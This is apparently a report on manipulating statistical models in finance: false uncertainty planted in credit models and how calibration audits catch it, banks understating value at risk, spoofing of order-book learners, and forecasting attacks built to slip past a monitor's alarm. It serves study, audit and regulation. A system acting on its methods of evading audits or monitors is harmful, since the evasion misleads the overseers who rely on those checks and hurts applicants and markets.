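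A calibration audit can detect the attack. The 9,000 test records include about 194 targeted applicants. If the model is 60% confident about each, it should be right about 116 times. With 93.73% accuracy, it is right about 182 times, far more than 60% confidence would imply.

The auditor may not know which group to look at, so the audit sorts all applicants by confidence and checks each band. The targeted band also contains people the lender did not target but for whom the model's confidence is also low, which reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to the reported 11 (0.1135). If the model's confidence in those people is accurate, the targeted applicants make up about a third of the band.

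Checking each band matters because the overall average can hide the problem. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall calibration error of between 0.01 and 0.03, since no model is perfectly calibrated. The attacked credit model's overall error of 0.0292 would pass at the upper limit, but its error of 0.1135 in one band is much harder to excuse.

An auditor should still check accuracy. When ε is zero, the model's predictions for the targeted group have about 50% confidence and are right about 51% of the time, so they look well calibrated. But accuracy falls by 42 percentage points in that group and by 0.75 points overall.

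### Auditing a secret model

A lender may refuse to hand its model to an auditor, since competitors could copy it and applicants could learn how to cheat it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit, called Confidential Guardian, that uses zero-knowledge proofs. With such a proof, the lender can convince the auditor that a statement about the hidden model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The audit works as follows:

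1. The lender commits to a model. This is like putting it in a sealed envelope, so the lender can't swap it later without the auditor noticing.
2. The auditor supplies reference records with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on each record and proves that the result came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the records into confidence bands. For each band it keeps encrypted totals of the number of records, the confidence and the correct answers.
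5. The lender proves that the gap between accuracy and confidence in every band is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Step 3 alone wouldn't be enough, because a Mirage model really produces the low confidence scores. The proof would only confirm that the lender had run the Mirage model correctly. Proving that the lender trained the model honestly would be more direct, but so far this is feasible only for simple models.

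The credit audit took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per record on a laptop. For 9,000 records, that is about an hour and 25 gigabytes, which a bank could easily handle. Large image models needed up to 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image. At that rate, an audit with the 4,741 test photographs of faces would take about 18 days on the same laptop. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using smaller reference sets or spreading the work over several computers.

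### When the audit fails

The audit can't detect false uncertainty about people who are missing from the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from these data, the attack became much harder to detect. By the estimate above, the band contains about 194 targeted applicants and 380 others. Without 90% of the targeted applicants, the gap would shrink to about 1.6 percentage points, less than the error expected by chance in a band that size.

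Lending makes this problem worse. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so it has no repayment record for people who gave up during the review. After a few years of Mirage, the lender's files may contain hardly any recent loans to the targeted group. The auditor would need older loans or data from other lenders.

The lender itself could also supply the reference data and keep them secret. This is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust the lender to include everyone. The approach therefore suits a hospital checking its own software better than a regulator who suspects fraud.

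A failed audit doesn't prove an attack either, because models that nobody has tampered with can also be badly calibrated. In a band with 25 records and 60% confidence, accuracy would typically differ from confidence by about ten percentage points by chance alone. The auditor should allow larger gaps in small bands and treat a failure as a reason to investigate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) also points out that calibration can't by itself correct a model that ranks its uncertain cases in the wrong order.

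Finally, the audit covers only the model the lender committed to, so a dishonest lender might show the auditor one model and use another on its customers. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove that each customer's result came from the committed model, which seems practical at 0.42 seconds per application. These proofs don't cover the human reviewers, who could still treat the targeted group worse.

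### Whether a review triggers a notice in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify applicants of "adverse action" and either give specific reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the law, defines adverse action mainly as refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. Sending a file to a human reviewer is not a refusal, so it probably doesn't trigger these duties by itself.

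The lender can't keep the file in review indefinitely, because a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule gives it 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. But *Inquiries, Applications & Regulation B*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that an application is complete only when the lender has all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that kind of loan. A lender that regularly asks "uncertain" applicants for more documents could argue that their applications are incomplete until the documents arrive.

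The lender can then send a notice of incompleteness with a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has met its notification duties, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The lender also owes no notice to an applicant who expressly withdraws, under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. An applicant who tires of the review and gives up may therefore never receive a written reason.

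A lender must give specific reasons for refusing a loan if the applicant's incomplete file contains enough information for a decision. Under the CFPB commentary, "incomplete application" can't be one of those reasons. "The model was uncertain" would probably not be specific enough.

The lender must keep records of abandoned and withdrawn applications. A regulator who suspects a Mirage-like scheme could compare how often applicants from different groups drop out, which would show much more than comparing refusals.

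### Proving discrimination

A lender that avoids the notice may still break the law, because the ban on discrimination covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including a review. The ban applies to discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. It doesn't cover credit scores or the purpose of a loan, such as home improvement, so only the age limit in the experiment raises the question of illegal discrimination.

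Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it to predict repayment as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender might use this exception to defend treating people under 35 differently, but a model trained to misstate its confidence would have trouble qualifying as statistically sound.

Since 21 July 2026, a regulator also has to prove more. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal because it hurt a protected group disproportionately and had no good justification. The new rule still bans lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies to disadvantage such a group. Mirage is deliberate, so it would remain illegal if it targeted people by race or sex. But a high referral rate is no longer enough to prove a violation under the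 rule, and a failed calibration audit doesn't show intent. The best evidence would be the training code, because it has to specify the targeted group by rule or by example.

The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A request for three more payslips is unlikely to violate the ban.

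Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that the rule weakens central protections. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects alone. The Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home improvement loans but not age discrimination.

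US rules already include something close to a calibration check. Lenders that use age in a scoring system must periodically confirm that the system still predicts risk, and the official commentary suggests comparing the share of late payers in each score range. However, the lender runs this check itself, and it would leave out most of Mirage's victims because people who never got a loan have no payment record to compare.

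### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used to establish it, in the instructions for use.

The article doesn't mention calibration, and a lender could truthfully report 91.78% accuracy for the attacked credit model. A regulator could reply that calibration is also a relevant measure when confidence decides which applicants are sent for review, but the wording leaves this open to dispute. The security requirements cover poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, but they fit this case poorly because they concern attacks by unauthorised third parties, and the lender is changing its own model. A regulator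 would have a stronger case under the Act's requirement to manage risks to fundamental rights.

The Act also requires providers to look for bias in their training data. A search limited to the data would miss Mirage, which can leave every record intact and change only the training objective. In exceptional cases, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find bias, and these data could help show whether an audit covers everyone. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, bars them from passing these data on or letting other parties see them, which makes an outside audit harder. In a zero-knowledge audit, the lender could keep the data secret, but the auditor would have to trust the lender's choice of records.

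None of these high-risk requirements applies to credit scoring yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amended Act doesn't say whether retraining a model to be less confident about one group would count as such a change.

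## Bank risk models: traders who make losses look less likely

A lender can gain by making its model unsure of chosen applicants, but a bank that estimates its own trading losses can gain by making those losses look less likely. Traders may then take larger positions, and the bank may hold less capital against them. The people who profit work for the bank, and some of them help choose the model or supply its data.

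### One number that limits a trader

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. If daily results follow a normal distribution around zero, that loss is 2.33 standard deviations. With an estimated standard deviation of $50 million, VaR is $116 million, and a trader with a VaR limit of $100 million has to sell something. If the estimate falls to $40 million, VaR is $93 million, and the trader can keep the same portfolio. Lowering the estimate is an overconfidence attack that does not change the expected profit.

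Analysts can defend many estimates of the correlation between two positions. Suppose a trader buys one group of contracts and sells a similar group, each with a daily standard deviation of $100 million. If their correlation is 0.90, the gains on one side offset most of the losses on the other, and VaR for the pair is $104 million. If the correlation is 0.95, VaR falls to $74 million. Few managers could say which correlation is right, especially for a market crisis.

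VaR also leaves out the size of the worst losses. Suppose a position earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $500 million on the other day. It loses an average of $1.5 million a day, but its one-in-100 VaR shows no loss because the $500 million loss happens less often than one day in 100. A trader can therefore stay within a VaR limit by taking risks whose large losses are too rare to affect VaR.

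### Counting the bad days

The standard check is backtesting, which compares each day's VaR with what the portfolio then gained or lost. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct one-in-100 VaR about 2.5 times. The Basel rules that applied to the banks in this section based much of their required trading capital on VaR times a multiplier. Four or fewer of these breaches kept the multiplier at 3, eight raised it to 3.75, and ten or more raised it to 4.

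The table assumes a true deviation of $50 million. It simplifies the rules, which used ten-day losses and added other charges. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Estimated deviation | VaR | Expected breaches in 250 days | Capital before the count | Capital after the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 116 | 2.5 | 349 | 349 |
| 40 | 93 | 8 | 279 | 349 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 209 | 279 |
| 25 | 58 | 31 | 174 | 233 |

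If a bank understates the deviation by a fifth, the higher multiplier cancels the saving, but only after the breaches occur. A bank that understates it by half still saves a third of the capital afterwards, because the multiplier is capped at 4. The larger understatement is riskier than the table suggests, however, because a supervisor can forbid a model that performs so badly. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes understating risk as a trade-off between lower capital now and penalties later if the supervisor detects it. The paper also cites an estimate that trading portfolios made up 10% of US banks' assets in 2017, up from 2.5% in the early 1990s.

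One year of data often isn't enough to tell whether a model is correct. A correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches, and a model that understates the standard deviation by a fifth has about a 10% chance of four or fewer. The count also depends on honest daily results, because a trader can remove a breach from the record by spreading a large loss over several days.

### How the London position grew

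JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its trades became so large in early 2012 that others in the market called the trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. Much of what is known comes from a review the bank published in January 2013 and a report by a US Senate subcommittee two months later.

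The portfolio had begun as protection against defaults. At the end of 2011, managers wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the adjusted total on which regulators base capital requirements. The traders estimated that closing enough positions would cost about $500 million. Instead, they added positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* summarises the bank's explanation that the loss came from a misguided attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while keeping the office profitable.

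The warning systems worked at first. The CIO had a $95 million limit on its VaR, the daily loss it should exceed on five days in 100. It passed this limit in mid-January and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers approved temporary increases while they waited for a new model. The CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, according to the Senate report. By mid-April, one measure of the portfolio's sensitivity to credit markets was more than 1,000% over its limit.

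Another of the bank's models estimated the loss over a year that the portfolio should exceed only one time in 1,000. In late February the estimate was $6.3 billion, two to three times earlier results. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as garbage. The increase may have given him some reason to doubt it, but the portfolio lost about that much within the year.

### A new model and a wrong division

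The CIO's new VaR model took effect at the end of January 2012. It cut the office's reported VaR by about half and ended the breach. In April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million.

The analyst who designed the new model worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data into them by hand. The bank's review found that CIO staff, who were over their limit, had urged the model reviewers to hurry. The reviewers approved the model after limited backtesting and without fixing the operational problems they had noticed.

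One spreadsheet formula was meant to calculate the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change. If a rate rose from 1.00 to 1.10, for example, the formula gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The review concluded that this had probably halved the volatility and lowered VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) fairly treats it as a common kind of spreadsheet error, but most common errors are caught before a bank approves a model that controls its trading limits.

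It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this formula, because the new model changed other things too. CIO staff had long thought the old model too cautious, so they may have believed the new figure. Still, a figure half the correct size is easy to detect. If results are normally distributed, losses should exceed the correct five-in-100 figure about once a month and the halved figure about four times a month. A few weeks of honestly reported daily results would have given the reviewers good reason to look at the formulas.

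Few people in the office could insist on that. According to the trade magazine CFO, the review found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's chief risk officer was new to the job in early 2012.

### Positions valued at convenient prices

Besides VaR, which concerns possible losses, the traders had to report how much the portfolio had already lost. Many of its contracts had no single market price, only a lower price at which dealers would buy and a higher one at which they would sell. The CIO had usually used a value near the middle of this range. From late January, according to the Senate report, its traders increasingly chose whichever end made their losses smaller.

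Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the values, kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the reported values and the midpoints. By 16 March the difference had reached $432 million. In a recorded call that day, Iksil complained that he could not keep this up. On 10 April the traders reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then raised it to about $400 million some 90 minutes later.

The banks on the other side of the trades valued the same contracts differently and demanded more collateral from JPMorgan. These disputes peaked at $690 million. A bank can use such demands to check its traders' valuations, because the counterparties would lose money by accepting the traders' values. JPMorgan's own price-checking unit, which relied partly on spreadsheets, had found the valuations within its permitted ranges and made only small corrections.

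JPMorgan told investors on 10 May 2012 that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank also described its disclosure controls as effective that day. In July the bank said it no longer trusted the traders' valuations and cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The total loss reached at least $6.2 billion.

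### Who was punished, and for what

In September 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the SEC, two US bank regulators and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and it admitted wrongdoing to the SEC. A month later it agreed to pay another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator. Shareholders bore the trading loss and the penalties. Depositors and taxpayers covered none of it because the bank still made a profit of $21 billion in 2012, but a smaller bank might not have survived the loss.

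US prosecutors charged Grout and his manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, with fraud for allegedly hiding losses through false valuations. Iksil agreed to testify and avoided charges. Spain refused to extradite Martin-Artajo, and Grout was in France, which doesn't extradite its citizens. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the case because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony, given his later statements and writings. The SEC soon also dropped its civil case against the two men, so no court decided whether they had committed fraud.

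The parts of this case support different conclusions, though it is often told as a single story of cheating. The evidence of deliberate mismarking is strong, because someone recorded the gap between the reported values and the midpoints as it grew, but the mismarking remains an allegation against the two men. The replacement of the VaR model looks like convenient modelling. People who needed a lower number pressed for a model that produced one, and few of their colleagues asked why it was so much lower. No prosecutor charged anyone over that. The wrong division was most likely an honest error, but an error that doubled VaR would probably not have lasted nearly as long, because the traders would have complained the same day.

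### Banks that are short of capital

In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks generally understate risk by comparing their reported VaR with their later trading results. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR (a "breach") substantially more often in the next quarter. In their first draft, released in 2014, they estimated that there were three times as many breaches after equity fell by one standard deviation. The effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

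Equity often falls because markets have become turbulent, and turbulence also causes breaches when a bank estimates VaR from calmer months. This would produce much the same pattern without any dishonesty. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. There is no reason to expect market turbulence to change at the same point, so the results there support the incentive explanation, though they don't show who lowered a figure or how. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a World Economic Forum article on the study, concludes that banks' reported risk is least informative when accurate figures matter most.

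Syndicated loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks lend to the same company, whose chance of default is the same for all of them. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for these loans. They still found this after controlling for permanent differences between banks, such as a habit of optimistic modelling. Banks may still have different information about a borrower, but it is hard to see why those with less capital would consistently have more favourable information.

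Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the capital rules in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. In 2007, Germany began to let banks use their own default estimates to set their capital requirements. Banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, so for a while a company could have one loan under the new rules and another under the old ones, where the requirement didn't depend on the bank's estimate. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often but required less capital. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it.

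Suppose a company's true default probability is 1.75% a year and a bank reports 1%. Under the Basel formula for corporate loans, with a loss of 45% on default and 2.5 years to run, the bank must hold $74 million of capital per $1 billion lent, instead of the $88 million required with the true figure.

The financial crisis began just after the reform, and default estimates for an average year will be too low in a recession. Behn and colleagues removed much of this problem by comparing loans from the same period. Another difficulty is that banks helped decide which portfolios moved first. Banks may also have responded to the rules by lending to riskier companies once capital was cheaper, which would explain some of the extra defaults without any false estimates. But that would not explain why the estimates were too low, and the higher interest rates make it less likely that banks were simply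 unaware of the risk.

### What a Bayesian model would have changed

JPMorgan's VaR models were not Bayesian. They estimated possible losses mainly from past market movements and treated the result as known. The studies across banks used whatever estimates the banks reported and didn't sort them by method. A few of the default estimates may have been Bayesian, but the results don't depend on whether they were.

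If results are normally distributed with a known mean of zero, averaging over the possible standard deviations under a standard vague prior gives a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the estimated deviation is $50 million, ten days of data give a VaR of $138 million instead of the normal distribution's $116 million. With 250 days, the VaR is $117 million. JPMorgan had plenty of daily market data, so this correction alone would hardly have affected its limits.

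It would not have corrected the spreadsheet either. If every recorded price change is half its true size, the posterior converges on half the true standard deviation, and more data only narrow it around that wrong value. It also would not correct false valuations, which can distort the backtest even if the VaR calculation uses market prices and so leaves them out.

Averaging over the old and the new model might have helped more. Suppose the old model gives a standard deviation of $50 million and the new one $25 million, so that their VaR figures are $116 million and $58 million. If the bank gives each model a probability of 50%, the combined VaR is $103 million, still over the $100 million limit. The combined figure is much closer to the old model's because that model has the wider distribution and produces nearly all the extreme losses. But if the bank gives the new model a probability of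 80%, the combined VaR falls to $83 million, and the traders would presumably have argued for that higher probability.

The prior matters more for loans, where defaults are scarce. If none of a bank's 100 borrowers in some category has defaulted, the simple estimate of the default rate is zero. A prior centred on 1% gives an estimate of 0.5% if it has the weight of 100 borrowers, and 0.9% if it has the weight of 900. A bank that is short of capital has an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate to the more cautious one. A supervisor would at least see the choice of prior written down, rather than buried in a spreadsheet as an adjustment.

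### US guidance since April 2026

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan's model reviewers approved the new VaR model, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance that called for independent validation. Those two agencies and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws several related documents, including the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework.

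The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main checks. Experts who have enough knowledge, independence and standing to force a change should challenge a model throughout its life. Banks should compare its output with real outcomes, for example by backtesting, and usually validate it before first use. The guidance also mentions conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

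Other parts of the guidance would give a hurried trading desk more arguments. A bank may use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need, provided it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use. A desk that has broken its VaR limit can always claim such a need. The guidance also makes rigour and effectiveness the test of validation, rather than how the bank organises its risk department. This avoids some pointless bureaucracy, but an outsider can check an organisation chart more easily than the quality of a review.

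The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets". The 2011 version did not expressly exclude them, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, whatever software it ran on, because it applied statistical theory. A spreadsheet that only compares traders' valuations with dealers' quotes might not count, even though the London losses also involved one.

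The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and they say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The capital rules, which are binding, separately require backtesting and validation. The guidance still covers ordinary statistical models, including Bayesian ones, but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC bulletin says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use those technologies.

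## Markets: fake orders aimed at traders who learn from orders

JPMorgan's traders could understate their risk because they worked inside the bank. On an exchange, traders use each other's orders to judge what an asset is worth, so anyone with an account can feed data to other people's models. Someone who places misleading orders can then buy or sell at the resulting prices.

### A market maker who learns from each trade

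A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which it will sell (the ask). Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*, showed that having some customers who know more than the market maker is enough to create a gap between the two prices, even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit on average. The ask is what the market maker will expect the asset to be worth if the next customer buys, and the bid is what it will expect the asset to be worth if the next customer sells.

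Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. 30% of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 1 and sell if it is worth 0. The other 70% buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 1, the next customer buys with a probability of 0.30 + 0.35, or 0.65. If it is worth 0, only the random buyers buy, and the probability is 0.35. After one purchase, Bayes' rule gives

P(worth 1 | buy) = (0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.65

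Each further purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 1 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each sale divides them by the same number.

| Trades so far | Estimated value | Bid | Ask | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One purchase | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.275 | 0.48 |
| Two purchases | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.865 | 0.215 | 0.42 |

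A manipulator who knows nothing about the asset can cause the same changes by buying twice, which raises the market maker's estimate and makes the market maker surer of it. Selling twice would then return the estimate to 0.50 and widen the gap to 0.30 again, so whether false trades raise or lower uncertainty depends on what the market maker already believes.

In Glosten and Milgrom's fuller model, the gap tends to shrink as trades accumulate, and the market maker's estimate approaches that of the informed traders. This result assumes the market maker knows how likely informed and uninformed customers are to arrive. A manipulator breaks that assumption by trading in a pattern the market maker doesn't expect.

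### Why real trades are an expensive way to mislead

The manipulator pays 0.65 for the first unit and 0.775 for the second, or 1.425 in total. Selling both back brings in 0.65 and then 0.50, or 1.15, so the manipulator loses 0.275 to the market maker. This loss equals the amount by which the two purchases raised the estimate. The same holds for any number of purchases, because the price of each unit already includes the effect of buying it. An honest customer who arrives after the two purchases pays 0.865 instead of 0.65.

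The manipulator may still profit overall by holding a position elsewhere. For example, ten contracts that pay out according to the market maker's estimate after the second purchase would gain 2.75 in total, ten times the cost of moving the estimate.

Real trades can also be profitable by themselves if prices don't respond to orders in proportion to their size. Suppose an order for n shares moves the price by √n. A trader who starts at a price of 100 and buys nine shares one at a time pays 101 for the first and 109 for the last, or 945 in total. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only 3, to 106, and brings in 954. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) identifies this kind of non-linear response as a potential source of manipulation, and examines whether trading software can discover such manipulation by trial and error.

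### Orders that nobody means to fill

A cheaper method works if the market maker also learns from limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price. They wait in a public list, the order book, until someone accepts them or the trader who placed them cancels. Suppose a new limit order is an offer to buy 55% of the time when the asset is worth 1, and 45% of the time when it is worth 0. Each offer to buy then multiplies the odds by about 1.22. A manipulator could proceed as follows:

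1. Buy one unit for 0.65.
2. Post six offers to buy, at prices too low for anyone to accept soon. The market maker's estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.86.
3. Sell the unit at the new bid of 0.77.
4. Cancel the six offers.

The manipulator gains 0.12, whereas buying and selling without the fake offers would have lost 0.15. At least four fake offers are needed to cover the cost, though three come close. If the market maker stops counting the offers once they disappear, its estimate recovers, but by then it has overpaid.

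Placing fake orders to mislead other traders is called spoofing. The US Dodd-Frank Act, as quoted by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), defines it by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone fills it. "Layering" is a related term for placing many orders on one side of the book to move the price.

Michael Coscia, a New Jersey trader, was the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. In 2011 his software placed small orders that he wanted filled, along with large orders on the other side of the market that it cancelled within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of the large ones. He made about $1.4 million in less than three months. In 2013 the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, made him give up that sum, fined him the same amount and banned him from trading for a year. The British regulator fined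 him about $900,000. The jury found him guilty in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in 2016. The case depended on his attempt to mislead traders who reacted to orders, not on whether their software was Bayesian.

Recent American cases involve similar sums. *California Trader Admits To $1.3M Securities Spoofing Scheme* (Price, 2026) reports that a day trader pleaded guilty in June 2026 and also settled with the SEC. *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims* (Price, 2026) reports that a Las Vegas trader agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle civil claims that he had made over $1.1 million in four years of spoofing. A penalty of that size would deter a trader who cares only about money from seeking a $1.1 million gain if the chance of being caught is above about 73%. Prison probably deters people more than such a settlement.

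### Simulated traders who read the order book

Court cases reveal what a spoofer earned but rarely what everyone else lost. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, measured both in a simulated market for one asset, with 28 or 65 ordinary traders and 10,000 time steps. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader sees it only with some error, and combines the new observation with the previous estimate by Bayes' rule:

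new estimate = (σₙ² × old estimate + σ̃² × observation) / (σₙ² + σ̃²)

Here σₙ² is the variance of the observation error and σ̃² is the trader's uncertainty about the old estimate. A trader who is already fairly sure of the old estimate therefore gives a new observation little weight.

Some traders set their prices from this estimate and their own wish to hold the asset. Others also learn from the order book. For each price they might offer, they estimate the chance that someone will accept it. For a buyer considering price P, that chance is

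(accepted bids at P or less + asks at P or less) / (the same two counts + rejected bids at P or more)

Suppose a buyer remembers three accepted bids and three asks at or below a price P, and six rejected bids at or above P. The buyer estimates the chance that a bid at P will be accepted as 6/12, or 50%. If a spoofer adds twelve bids that count as rejected, the estimated chance falls to 6/24, or 25%, and the buyer offers more. The buyer uses this rule of thumb, rather than Bayes' rule, to turn a Bayesian estimate into a price. The spoofer in this market distorts that calculation without changing the Bayesian estimate.

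The spoofer kept a fake order for 200 units just below the best bid and replaced it whenever the best bid changed. Wang and colleagues assumed that the spoofer could react instantly and that ordinary traders dealt in single units, so no one could fill the fake order, whereas real spoofers run the risk that someone will.

When the spoofer arrived and the ordinary traders kept their earlier strategies, prices rose. In the markets with 28 traders, those who learned from the order book lost 184 on average as a group, and the others gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The traders who ignored the book gained because the misled traders offered them better prices.

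In a separate test, the spoofer bought one unit, either waited or spoofed for 1,000 steps, and then sold. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market, and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. These gains of about 4 are small compared with other traders' losses in the first test, which were well over 100. The comparison is rough because the first spoofer was active nine times as long, and a spoofer with more units to sell would earn more. But it suggests that the spoofer's profit, which prosecutors usually cite, is a poor measure of the harm.

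Spoofing moved prices more in the market with fewer traders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *The Effect of Liquidity* that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in simulated markets where trading was easier. Wang and colleagues cite a study of real accounts on the Korea Exchange, in which spoofers usually chose volatile shares in small companies.

### When learning from orders still pays

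Traders who know about spoofing might stop reading the order book. To see whether they would, Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria in nine kinds of market, which differed in how much the asset's value moved and how accurately traders could observe it. An equilibrium is a mixture of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another.

Most of these markets still had traders who learned from the order book after the spoofer arrived. In markets with 65 traders where the value moved little, 71% to 95% of traders learned from the book without spoofing, and 70% to 80% did with spoofing. Learning from the book is most profitable in such markets because there are many past orders and they remain relevant. It also helps traders whose own information is poor. In large markets where the value moved a lot and traders could observe it fairly well, the share who learned from the book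 was 32% to 37% without spoofing and fell to 29% or, in some equilibria, to zero with it.

Traders would often lose more by ignoring the order book than they do from spoofing. In the 28-trader market with small movements and accurate information, the traders' total gains were about 18,200 without spoofing and 18,076 with it. The total was 16,929 when Wang and colleagues didn't let anyone learn from orders. But in the 65-trader market with small movements and very poor information, traders did slightly better when nobody learned. A spoofer can still usually find someone to mislead, because most traders are better off being misled occasionally than ignoring the book.

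### Moving a forecast without setting off its alarm

A model that updates continually can also check its own forecasts and warn its owner when they start to fail. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, designed an attack that avoids setting off such a warning. The monitor compares how well the current model and an alternative predicted each new observation:

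H_t = p(y_t | earlier data) / p_A(y_t | earlier data)

V_t = H_t × min(1, V_{t−1})

Here p comes from the current model and p_A from the alternative. V_t falls when the current model predicts badly several times in a row, and the monitor raises an alarm if V_t drops below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Three observations that are each half as likely under the current model as under the alternative take V_t to 0.125 and set off the alarm. If the ratio is 0.9 each time, V_t falls only to 0.73 and there is no alarm.

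Naveiro's attacker looks for false data that change the owner's decision while keeping the lowest value of V_t as high as possible. In one example, a supermarket decides how much of a product to stock for a weekend. With the true sales figures, the best amount is 136 units. The attacker wants to reduce it to at most 116, a cut of about 15% (the paper calls it 20%). In the attack found by the search, the falsified sales decline gradually over the previous three weekends, so the model adapts to lower demand without the monitor flagging the data. An attack that kept the total change to the data small also reached 116, but the monitor would have caught it. A perturbation budget, the usual limit in attacks on a single application, is therefore a poor measure of how visible an attack on a sequence is.

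In the other example, an insider adds fake visits to a website so that a company advertises there. The company needs a forecast of at least 105 visits to cover its costs, but the forecast without the fake visits is about 80. Slightly inflating the traffic over the last 20 periods was enough to reverse the company's decision.

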